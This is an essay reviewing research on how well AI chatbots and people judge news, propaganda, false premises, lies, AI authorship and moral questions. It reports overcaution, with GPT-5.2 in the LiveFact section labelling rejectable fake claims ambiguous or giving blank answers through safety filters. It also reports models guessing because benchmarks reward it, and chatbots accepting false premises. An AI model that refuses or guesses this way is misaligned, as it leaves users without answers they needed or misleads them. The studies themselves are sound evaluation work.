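Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on events too recent to be in their training text. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They had the model Gemini 3 Flash write 25 questions a day from each service's articles, 2,100 in all. Each question was about one detail, such as a date or a figure, and had five options, four of them plausible but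 wrong. The chatbots could search the web.

The six models chose the right option 88.1% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%) and GPT-5 (85.0%). GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%. A Gemini 3 Flash user would see a mistake about once in 22 questions, and a GPT-5 user about once in seven. The order at the very top means little, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions.

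The chatbots did much better when they were given answer options. On one day in April, the researchers asked the questions both ways, and accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 70 or 71% without. The lower figure is a better guide to what chatbot users would get, because they type questions without answer options. The marking was sometimes too strict, though. One article rounded the length of the India–Bangladesh border to 2,500 miles, so a chatbot that chose the standard figure of 4,096 kilometres (about 2,545 miles) was marked wrong.

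All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3%, compared with 89 to 91% for the other languages. They wrote fluent Hindi but often answered from English pages. For example, a BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots found English sources that gave 10 to 12%. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap arises because the BBC's Hindi service carries more local stories, which chatbots do worse on in every language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages.

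The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers. Search failures accounted for 71.5% of them. In 38.8% of all errors, the chatbot found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it found a page on the right topic but with different details. The chatbot found the right source and misread it in only 3.3%. Without web search, accuracy on the questions about US and Canadian news fell by 31 to 46 percentage points.

These results count against the idea that chatbots are indifferent to evidence, because their answers mostly followed whatever page they had found. But choosing what to search for and which page to believe is a large part of judging a factual claim. A person who always accurately repeated the first article she found would still be a poor judge. Users also cannot tell good answers by their links. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 85%, but Gemini 3 Pro was right more often.

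### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the story they are asking about. To imitate this, Suzgun and colleagues wrote 100 questions about US and Canadian news, each with one wrong detail, and put them to four of the chatbots. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The figure in the BBC article, 53%, came from a different organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform. The correct answer was therefore "insufficient information to answer", but 53% was also among the options.

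On ordinary questions from the same days, the four chatbots scored between 88 and 96%. On the altered ones they scored between 19 and 70%:

| Chatbot | Altered questions answered correctly | False premises noticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Random guessing among six options would be right about 17% of the time. While reasoning, Claude often identified the false premise but still chose a wrong option. Grok sometimes chose the correct option without mentioning the false premise.

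Users would probably be misinformed less often than the low scores suggest. A chatbot that answered 53% would have given the user the right figure but left her wrong about who calculated it. In a normal conversation, Claude might also have told her about the mistake it had detected. Neither point easily excuses GPT-5's result, because it accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

People make this kind of mistake too. In 1981 the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. Suzgun and colleagues didn't test people on the altered news questions, because they couldn't organise human readers quickly enough to use the same day's news.

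### Falsehoods that people are spreading

Some false premises come from propaganda. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, the company whose ratings Loru and colleagues used as their standard, asked six popular chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All six pointed out that the premise was wrong.

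The monastery story was one of 15 falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. The testers wrote two questions about each, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. They counted a falsehood as debunked only if the chatbot challenged it at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did all this about three quarters of the time.

Some of the failed answers were partly right. When the testers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point. Le Point had never published such a report, and the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. That warning might have led a careful reader to doubt the claim, but many people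 would have stopped reading before they reached it.

NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine's links failed if every relevant one on the first page of results repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the links, while the AI summaries that some search engines put above their links failed more often. The comparison favors the search engines, because a page with one accurate link and eight false ones would pass, even though a user might click on any of them.

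NewsGuard's own tests give somewhat different figures. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* that 11 AI tools repeated false pro-China claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. They attribute the difference to the sources available in each language. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. This failure rate is hard to interpret because it combines refusals, which leave the user uninformed, with answers that mislead her.

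According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), leading AI tools repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over that year the tools went from declining nearly a third of the questions to answering all of them, so some of the rise in false claims may reflect a greater willingness to answer.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a list of chatbot mistakes, mostly about images and video. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all mistook a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power station for a real one. Grok repeated the mistake after Full Fact published an article about the picture. People were also sharing real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates with a false caption, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly identified the video as AI-generated.

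We can't calculate an error rate from a list of mistakes unless we also know how many answers were right, but the list does show a weakness that the text-based tests would miss. A chatbot can check a written claim by searching for its words, but a new fake picture may have no matching text anywhere, so the chatbot has to judge it mostly by looking.

### When caution counts as an error

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when there is too little evidence for a verdict. They had a model write 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025, some real, some fake and some impossible to verify, and checked the claims themselves. They then gave each model the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day, or three days after, and asked it to label each claim real, fake or ambiguous.

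With only the early evidence, "ambiguous" was the correct label for 3,698 of the claims, or 84%, so a model that gave that answer every time would have been right that often. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse, getting 81% of the claims right at that stage. The older Llama-3.3-70B got only 24% because it kept calling ambiguous claims real or fake. But on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight, GPT-5.2 came first of the 18 models in the main comparison.

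By the day of the headline, there was enough evidence to reject 1,390 of the claims as fake. GPT-5.2 rejected 83.2% of them, called three (0.2%) real, labelled 10.6% ambiguous and gave no answer for 6.0%. It therefore made about 77 times as many errors from excess caution as from accepting false claims.

Some of that caution looks reasonable. One fake claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered that the coverage didn't clearly support this and called the claim ambiguous. Xu and colleagues marked the answer wrong because they thought the evidence ruled out the demand. But the evidence in their dataset consists of page titles, outlet names and publication times, and titles alone seem unlikely to rule out a private demand. The empty answers are more clearly a fault, which the researchers attribute to safety filters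 that react to names of politicians and war zones.

The tests give different results mainly because they count different things as failures:

| Test | Task | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suzgun and colleagues, ordinary questions | Find a detail in the day's news | Choosing a wrong option | 12% on average |
| Suzgun and colleagues, altered questions | Cope with a wrong detail in the question | Choosing a wrong option | 30 to 81% |
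| NPR | Respond to propaganda | Repeating it or challenging it only in part | About 25% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Reject false claims using supplied evidence | "Real", "ambiguous" or no answer | 17% |

The tools also differed, since NPR's chatbots could search for fact-checks while GPT-5.2 had to use the evidence it was given. The models in all these tests are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the patterns of error are more likely than the percentages to hold for newer models.

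### Adding to a document

Even when a user gives a chatbot the document to summarise, it can add information that the document doesn't support. Vectara publishes a leaderboard of how often this happens, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes its figures for 22 October 2026. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5 and 19.2%. Newer models weren't consistently better. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

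A statement in a summary can be true even if the source doesn't support it. For example, a model summarising an article about Paris might add that the city is in France, which is correct but may not be in the article. A model that writes longer summaries also has more opportunities to add unsupported statements.

The rates also depend on the software Vectara uses to check what a document supports. Hobbs and Hinson tested their own company's checker on 29,320 claims from a public benchmark, and it scored 79.5%, about level with the best published result. This score is the average of the share of supported claims it accepted and the share of unsupported claims it caught. If a checker wrongly flagged even 5% of faultless summaries, those false flags would make up a large part of a reported rate of 6.5%. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence that one is more faithful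 than another.

### Why guessing pays

LiveFact's caution is unusual, since most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues see this as one reason that models guess. If a model's best answer has a 25% chance of being right, guessing has an expected score of 0.25 on such a test, and declining to answer scores 0. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would have an expected score of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

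OpenAI reported results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. On accuracy alone, the older model is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer added a point and each wrong answer subtracted one, the newer model would score −4 per hundred questions and the older one −51.

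The argument explains why developers might train models to guess, but better marking wouldn't enable a model to answer more questions correctly. GPT-5-thinking-mini's number of correct answers didn't increase. If a chatbot declines to say when a politician was born, the user still has to look it up, but she is better off than if it had made up a date.

### Acknowledging a false belief

A widely reported study looks like more evidence that chatbots are bad with facts, but it measures something else. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and truth. One kind of question has this form, with a true or false statement in place of *p*:

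"I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?"

If a user writes that she believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether she believes it, the correct answer is yes, even though the capital is Canberra. GPT-4o answered 98.2% of these questions correctly when the stated belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models did much better when a third person held the false belief. The newer models in the study were right about 95% of the time for false beliefs held by someone such as James or Mary, and 62.6% of the time for the user's own.

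A model that answers "No, Canberra is the capital" has corrected the user, but KaBLE counts this as a mistake because it doesn't answer her question. Some press reports described such mistakes as a failure to correct false beliefs, but they are closer to the opposite. The mistake matters when the belief is the subject of the conversation. For example, a doctor has to know that a patient believes antibiotics cure colds before she can talk him out of it.

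Models accepted claims they should have challenged on the altered news questions, but on KaBLE they challenged claims they only had to acknowledge. A simple tendency to please the user doesn't easily explain both errors. The models may have responded to whether the statement was familiar and true, and given too little weight to the question around it. KaBLE tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages are weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026. Most adults would probably find KaBLE's questions trivial, though some might also be confused by a question that seems too easy.

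### How well people tell true news from false

Pfänder and Altay's analysis of news judgements draws on 67 articles and participants from 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, by an average of 1.12 standard deviations (*d* = 1.12). A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread.

If the ratings of true and false stories formed two bell curves of equal width, the average true story would get a higher rating than about 87% of false ones. A randomly chosen true story would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one about 79% of the time. A reader who drew a line halfway between the two averages and called everything above it true would be right about 71% of the time. So people do much better than chance but still make a lot of mistakes.

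People judged false stories more accurately than true ones (*d* = 0.32), so they erred more often by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. This may partly be because the experiments usually contain a much larger share of false stories than people meet in daily life, which gives participants good reason to be suspicious. If that doubt carries over to ordinary reading, a campaign that only teaches people to distrust the news could make their judgement worse.

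In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) combined the raw data from 31 experiments in which 11,561 people in the United States judged headlines. The participants correctly identified 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones. That corresponds to a discrimination score, *d′*, of about 0.93 and almost no bias toward answering "true" or "false", so these data don't show the excess doubt that Pfänder and Altay found.

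Older people and those who did better on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Education made no clear difference. The result for age is surprising because other researchers have found that older Americans share more false news online. Perhaps people share stories for reasons other than believing them. Democrats also did better than Republicans, although that result depends on which headlines the experimenters chose.

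People were more likely to call a headline true if it suited their politics or they thought they had seen it before. Political fit affected analytical thinkers more than others. The effect of familiarity resembles a weakness of language models, which can repeat a popular misconception because so many people have written it down.

The chatbots' score of about 75% in NPR's test can't be meaningfully compared with people's score of about 68% in these experiments, because the tasks differed. The chatbots had to write an answer and could search the web, while participants in headline experiments usually have to judge from the headline alone. NPR also chose falsehoods that state propagandists were pushing, which may be harder or easier to judge than the headlines in the experiments.

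### Doctors and AI on the same cases

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a more direct comparison that Microsoft made, with experts instead of ordinary readers. In the study, published in *Science*, generalist physicians and the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, worked through the same kind of simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis, so they couldn't just match a finished description to a disease.

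On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. The physicians were right 36% of the time, even though they could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, and a generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist, so the first result doesn't mean that doctors miss most diagnoses. Scores also depend on the test conditions. In a 2025 preprint about an earlier version of the system, Microsoft reported that physicians who couldn't use books, search engines or colleagues got only 20% of the journal's cases right. A team of specialists might do much better than 36%.

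The emergency cases are better evidence, because they are closer to what generalists see. Problems with the marking are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 33 percentage points. But a simulated case describes everything in words, which removes an advantage that doctors have in an emergency department, where they can see that a patient is grey and sweating before anyone has written it down. The accuracy figures also don't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who is well, since every patient in the journal's cases had something to find.

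One premise of the strong parity argument is that AI makes fewer mistakes than people on a particular task, and there is good evidence for this in simulated diagnosis. The only other comparison here that gave both the same task is Loru and colleagues' small study of 27 Italian news sites, in which the people had no training. Chatbots took the tests on news, propaganda and summaries without any people for comparison, and the headline experiments tested only people. A fair comparison on news would have to give people the same questions as the chatbots on the same day, along with a search engine and the option of saying that they don't know.

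## How well AI and people detect lies

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from honest statements. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments in which 24,483 people judged speakers in real time, without training or special aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of honest statements but only 47% of lies.

These rates amount to a mild truth bias and a *d′* of about 0.2, compared with 0.93 for the people who judged headlines in Sultan and colleagues' data. One likely reason for the gap is that readers can check a headline against what they already know, but have almost nothing to check a stranger's account of his weekend against. Police officers and others who deal with possible liars at work don't seem to be significantly more accurate than other people, according to research reviewed in *Humans incorrectly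 reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025).

### Wrong signs or weak signs

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people do so badly. People may look for the wrong signs, such as a speaker avoiding eye contact, or lying may produce few useful signs. If the first explanation were right, teaching people the correct signs should make them much better at catching liars.

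Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested both explanations by comparing each sign's correlation with actual lying to its correlation with judges' decisions that someone is lying. Judges tended to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Eye contact, which people say they rely on, had a correlation of only −0.15 with judges' decisions. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, they were wrong about what had influenced them.

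The signs that made people seem dishonest also largely matched the signs of real dishonesty, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.72 in two analyses. So people mostly use the right signs, but their accuracy is low because those signs are weak.

Stel and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, argue that distrust makes people rely more deliberately on false beliefs about how liars behave, which lowers their accuracy. The communication researcher Timothy Levine replies in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) that most supposed signs of lying are uninformative, not misleading. Someone who follows an uninformative sign will be right about half the time, and would do worse only if honest people showed the sign more often than liars. Levine accepts that careful thought helps when what the speaker says is informative.

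In *Deception and Deception Detection*, he also proposes that the average is 54% rather than 50% because a few people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most others look about equally honest whether or not they are lying. If one liar in six were obvious and judges guessed about everyone else, they would be right about 54% of the time.

If the signs of lying are weak, a car buyer would learn little from studying the seller's face. She would do better to ask which garage resprayed the door, because she can call the garage to check the answer.

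### Why believing people usually pays

Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. They usually don't consider that a speaker might be lying, he explains in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*. A motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else can make them suspicious, as the friend's remark about the paint did for the car buyer.

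He once thought of this tendency as lazy thinking, but came to see it as useful. Conversation would hardly work if people had to verify every sentence, and most people are honest most of the time. *A few prolific liars in Japan* describes a diary study in which American students reported about two lies a day and other adults about one. These averages are misleading because a few people tell most of the lies.

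A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, holds that people weigh whatever information they have through a kind of Bayesian reasoning, adjusting a starting expectation as evidence comes in. Levine and Street note in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories propose very different mental processes but often predict the same behaviour. Both theories treat people's habits of belief as adaptive.

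How well believing people works depends on the base rate. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, someone who hears a share *p* of lies will be right

0.61(1 − *p*) + 0.47*p*

of the time. That is 54% when half the statements are lies and about 60% when a tenth of them are. In the second case, someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time.

Someone who believes others by default would never catch liars by watching them, but people rarely catch liars that way. Levine and his colleagues found that outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession. Someone who believes by default can still change her mind then.

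### Programs trained on lies

Researchers have spent decades trying to build software that detects lies in text. They collect statements, label each one honest or deceptive, convert it into numbers (such as how often certain words appear), train a classifier to predict the labels, and test it on other statements.

Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports of such work and combined the results of 3,653 classifiers. The average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to an equal mix of lies and honest statements. Their statistical model also estimated how accuracy varied with the way researchers ran their studies:

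| What differed | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the statements came from | Offline experiments, 62.0% | Online experiments, 80.5% |
| Whether researchers could verify the lies | Yes, 82.2% | No, but they had told people to lie, 87.9% |
| What they tested the classifier on | A different dataset, 76.4% | The dataset it was trained on, using cross-validation, 81.1% |
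| The type of classifier | Large language models, 78.7% | Simpler statistical models, 79.9% |

(Most of these estimates are above 74.4% because they reflect the mix of lies and honest statements that the studies actually used, which was often unequal.)

The offline figure is the most worrying, because offline experiments include those in which researchers meet participants face to face. It is also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 76%. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they provide more examples to train on. Online studies may also do better because their datasets contain more accidental clues. About a quarter of the reports used one collection of hotel reviews, in which the honest reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A classifier could separate them by learning how paid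 workers write, without learning anything about lying.

Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements that researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of an object or accounts of a staged crime. In the most common design, researchers told some participants to lie and others to be honest, and trusted that they had done so. In about a quarter of the reports, researchers inferred who had lied from something else, such as a court's decision or human raters' impressions. Using raters to supply the correct answers is particularly odd in this field, since the software was built because people can't spot lies.

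Researchers also tried only 24% of the classifiers on an independent dataset, so most were never tested on a new kind of lie. Accuracy dropped by an average of 4.7 percentage points in those tests, but some classifiers fell to chance when the subject changed, for example from lies about opinions to lies about intentions.

Large language models brought no improvement, but this result is limited. It rests on 12 reports, and researchers had mostly just given the models instructions. Smaller language models such as BERT, which researchers usually trained further on examples of lies, did best, at 83.4%. The review also covers only work available by March 2025.

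Loconte and colleagues propose that accuracy has a ceiling of about 70–75%, because methods with little in common reach similar results. Experts who score statements by hand for features such as detail reach about 70%, and interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding reach 71%. These results suggest a ceiling, but an average isn't an upper limit. Accidental clues probably raise some of the results behind the 74.4% average, and poor labels lower others. The researchers say that current research conventions are unlikely to raise the ceiling, and they recommend pooling the field's data into one large multilingual collection. The evidence shows that 25 years of new software has made little difference to accuracy on this kind of data, but it doesn't show that higher accuracy is impossible.

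The classifiers' 74.4% and people's 54% are not directly comparable, because they mostly come from different material. A few studies have tested people and software on the same statements. In earlier work by Loconte and others on interview transcripts, laypeople were right 54.7% of the time, experts 59.4%, and two kinds of classifier 69.4% and 77.3%. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues paid people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. People judging the statements were right 46.5% of the time, and a classifier built on BERT was right 66.9% of the time.

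On some narrow tasks, software makes fewer mistakes than people, but it was trained on many labelled examples of the same kind and the people weren't.

### Asking a chatbot who is lying

Most people who want software to judge a seller's honesty will ask a chatbot rather than a classifier trained for the purpose. Early chatbots judged statements to be true more often than people did. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024), people judged 59 to 64% of statements to be true, depending on how the researchers asked, and were right 50 to 53% of the time. The AI systems, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and are now several generations old, judged 67 to 99% to be true.

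A different model was biased towards judging people honest in some tests and dishonest in others. For *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash watched or listened to recordings of people. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their friends, and it judged 72% of them honest. But when students denied cheating in a game, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that in one of the studies it caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of honest answers. On a set of interviews that people judge correctly more than 70% of the time, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. Giving it a persona, such as an FBI agent, made no meaningful difference.

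Models that reason before answering looked more promising. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) collected 4,800 judgements of hotel reviews from eight models. The reasoning models in its main comparison judged 59% of reviews honest, compared with 71% for the others. OpenAI's o3 did best, getting 74.5% right with one wording of the question, and was about equally accurate on honest and fake reviews. But these reviews came from the collection with the TripAdvisor problem, so o3 may have been telling the writers apart rather than detecting lies. Reasoning also didn't always reduce the bias towards calling reviews honest. With a neutral question, DeepSeek-R1 called 92.5% of reviews honest, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 called 60% honest.

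Court transcripts have a similar weakness. When researchers take the court's decision as the correct answer, a model can score well by predicting whom the court believed. Miah and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested models on trial testimony, hotel reviews and opinions about friends. According to a later summary by Markowitz and Levine, accuracy was nearly 80% on the testimony but only slightly above chance on the other two datasets.

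In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), Markowitz and Levine tested whether expert knowledge would help models detect lies. They gave four models passages from the literature on seven theories of deception. For each of 700 statements, software searched one theory's texts for the six most relevant passages and added them to the question. For comparison, the models also judged every statement with only a summary of the theory's principles. The 39,200 judgements were 54.6% correct overall, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no detectable difference.

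How often the models called statements honest depended heavily on the theory used. They called 88% of statements honest with truth-default theory, but only 32% with the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying. Accuracy stayed between 51 and 59% throughout. According to Markowitz and Levine, a theory gave the models a rule for deciding when they had no useful information, but did not supply that information.

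The four models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these studies can't rule out that the newest models are better at detecting lies. Testing them will require material with verified lies and no accidental clues.

### What an accusation is worth when lies are rare

Even 74.4% accuracy is much less useful than it sounds if most people are honest. Suppose 1,000 people each make a statement and 100 of them are lying. The table assumes that each judge catches lies and wrongly accuses honest people at the same rates as in the studies.

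| Judge | Liars caught | Honest people accused | Accusations that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, at Bond and DePaulo's rates | 47 | 351 | 12% |
| Classifier that is 74.4% accurate on both lies and honest statements | 74 | 230 | 24% |
| von Schenk and colleagues' classifier | 81 | 424 | 16% |

When a person accuses someone in this group of lying, she is right about one time in eight, hardly better than picking names at random. The 74.4% classifier is right about one time in four. That classifier is hypothetical, because Loconte and colleagues' average doesn't separate accuracy on lies from accuracy on honest statements. The split affects how many honest people are accused. The classifier in the last row, from von Schenk and colleagues, caught 81% of lies but recognised only 53% of honest statements, so it would accuse many more honest people.

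Training a classifier on data in which lies are rare could make it more cautious, but Loconte and colleagues' results suggest that this helps only partly. When 90% of the statements in a dataset were of the same kind, their model predicted an average accuracy of 83.6%, below the 90% a program would get by always giving the more common answer.

The 74.4% classifier's accusations would be right more often than wrong only if more than about 26% of the statements were lies. If lies stayed at 10%, or 100 of every 1,000 statements, and the classifier still caught 74 of them, it could wrongly accuse at most about eight of the 900 honest people for nine in ten of its accusations to be right, and no result in the review comes close to that.

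An insurer could still reasonably use such a classifier to decide which claims to look at first. A flag raises the chance that a claimant is lying from 10% to 24%. That may justify asking for a receipt but not refusing to pay, since about three out of four flagged claimants are telling the truth.

### How a lie detector changes who gets accused

People may not treat a flag so cautiously. Von Schenk and colleagues showed 2,040 people one weekend plan each and asked whether it was true. The judges knew that half the statements were lies. They earned a bonus for a correct answer and knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus.

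Without the classifier, 19% of judges accused the writer of lying. When every judge saw its prediction, 30% made an accusation, and accuracy rose from 46.5% to 56.5%. When judges could choose to buy the prediction for five pence, about a third bought it, and 32% of that whole group made an accusation.

When the classifier indicated a lie, 85% of the people who had bought the prediction made the accusation, compared with 40% of those who received it automatically. This could be because suspicious people are more likely to want a lie detector. To check, the researchers let another group ask for a prediction and then told them it was unavailable. Those who had asked didn't accuse significantly more often than those who hadn't, so the prediction itself seems to have made the difference.

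When everyone saw the prediction, people made more accusations, and 61% of all accusations were correct, up from 41% without it. But half the writers had lied. If people followed the same classifier among the 1,000 mostly honest speakers, 84% of their accusations would be false.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues found more resistance to AI predictions. They showed 373 people statements with predictions from an invented classifier, described as either 54% or 89% accurate. People followed the predictions more when the classifier was described as 89% accurate. But the more confident a prediction was, the further they departed from it, especially when it indicated a lie. The answer scale may explain part of this, because a confident prediction is near one end of the scale, far from any cautious answer. That wouldn't explain why people resisted predictions of a lie more than other predictions, which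 fits the reluctance von Schenk and colleagues saw. People's changes to the predictions either made the classifier's results worse or had no effect.

The two experiments suggest that a lie detector's effect depends on who uses it, though neither involved a real relationship or a lasting accusation. An employer who buys one to check job applicants is more like the people who paid for a prediction than those who were shown one without asking.

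### Why AI authorship is easier to detect

More capable models are much better at a task that looks similar to detecting lies, telling whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on one document at a time, with no search tool or examples. On prose, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, about as accurate as people are at detecting lies. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94% in late 2026. Among the 61 models with a score on a general index of AI capabilities, accuracy correlated with that score at 0.94.

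Untrained people also seem to find it hard to tell human writing from AI writing. In a Japanese study, *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (2025), participants correctly identified human-written texts only 31.5% of the time.

The best models also rarely accuse human writers falsely. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. At those rates, if AI wrote a tenth of a school's essays, well over 99% of the model's flags would be correct. The model also flagged about 0.5% of recent news articles that another detector had judged human. Even if all of those flags were mistakes and it made them as often on the school's human essays, about 96% of its flags there would be correct. Texts that mix human and AI writing are harder to classify. When a person had the ideas and a model wrote or polished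 the prose, Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose 81% of the time.

Written style probably gives a detector more evidence than lying does. An AI system's habits affect its word choice, punctuation and structure throughout a text, so a single page contains many small clues. The models in the study cited hedged claims and stories that state their morals outright, for example. Larger models have also been trained on a huge amount of writing, and familiarity clearly helps. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the human author of a story, it was right for 92% of stories by writers it had rated as very familiar, but for fewer than 2% of texts by people it had rated as unknown.

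A lie need not change the style of a statement. A seller who knows a car has been in a crash and one who doesn't can deny it in the same words. Liars may also describe a real journey and change one detail, which leaves most of the account true. And while many people publish AI text without disguising it, a liar is trying to sound truthful.

If the information isn't in the statement, a more capable model can't extract it. It could still help by finding evidence elsewhere, as people do when they catch lies in everyday life. For example, a chatbot with a search tool might find an old advertisement in which the car seller gave a different history. When the suspected liar is an AI system, researchers can also look for evidence in its activations.

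## How well AI and people judge right and wrong

Tests of moral judgement compare a judge's answer with majority opinion, expert opinion, the same judge's answers to similar cases, or a list of reasons that a good answer should mention. They use these standards because researchers can't verify what someone ought to do in the way they can sometimes verify who lied when they test lie detectors. The same answer can meet one standard and fail another.

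### Four scores for one answer

Suppose a mechanic confirms that the car was in a crash. The seller didn't know, and he has already spent the deposit on moving house. The buyer asks a chatbot whether it would be fair to back out and ask for her money back. It says yes, because she agreed to buy an undamaged car. But it suggests offering him a lower price first, since he acted in good faith and would struggle to repay her.

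Suppose 70% of people in a survey agree with the chatbot, while six out of ten ethicists think the buyer should accept a discount and keep her promise. The next day, the seller describes the same facts from his side, and the chatbot says the buyer should go through with the purchase. Its earlier answer to the buyer is right if judged by majority opinion but wrong if judged by expert opinion. The chatbot fails a test of consistency, but its reasons, which cover the seller's honesty and his loss, score well.

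Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They would treat the survey and the ethicists' judgments as fallible evidence about whether the buyer may back out. Anti-realists deny that moral claims can be true in this way, but they would interpret the scores differently from one another. One kind of relativist thinks the majority view in the buyer's society determines what is right there, and so would treat the survey as the ground truth. An expressivist thinks moral statements express attitudes rather than report facts, but could still criticise the chatbot for expressing inconsistent attitudes. An error theorist thinks all moral claims are false, so she would say the test measures conformity at most.

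Testing consistency avoids much of this dispute, but a chatbot that always sided with the seller would be perfectly consistent and often unfair.

Using majority opinion also requires deciding whose majority counts. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that language models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. A chatbot that matches a survey in Ohio could therefore still misjudge what most people in Lagos think.

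### Marking the reasons

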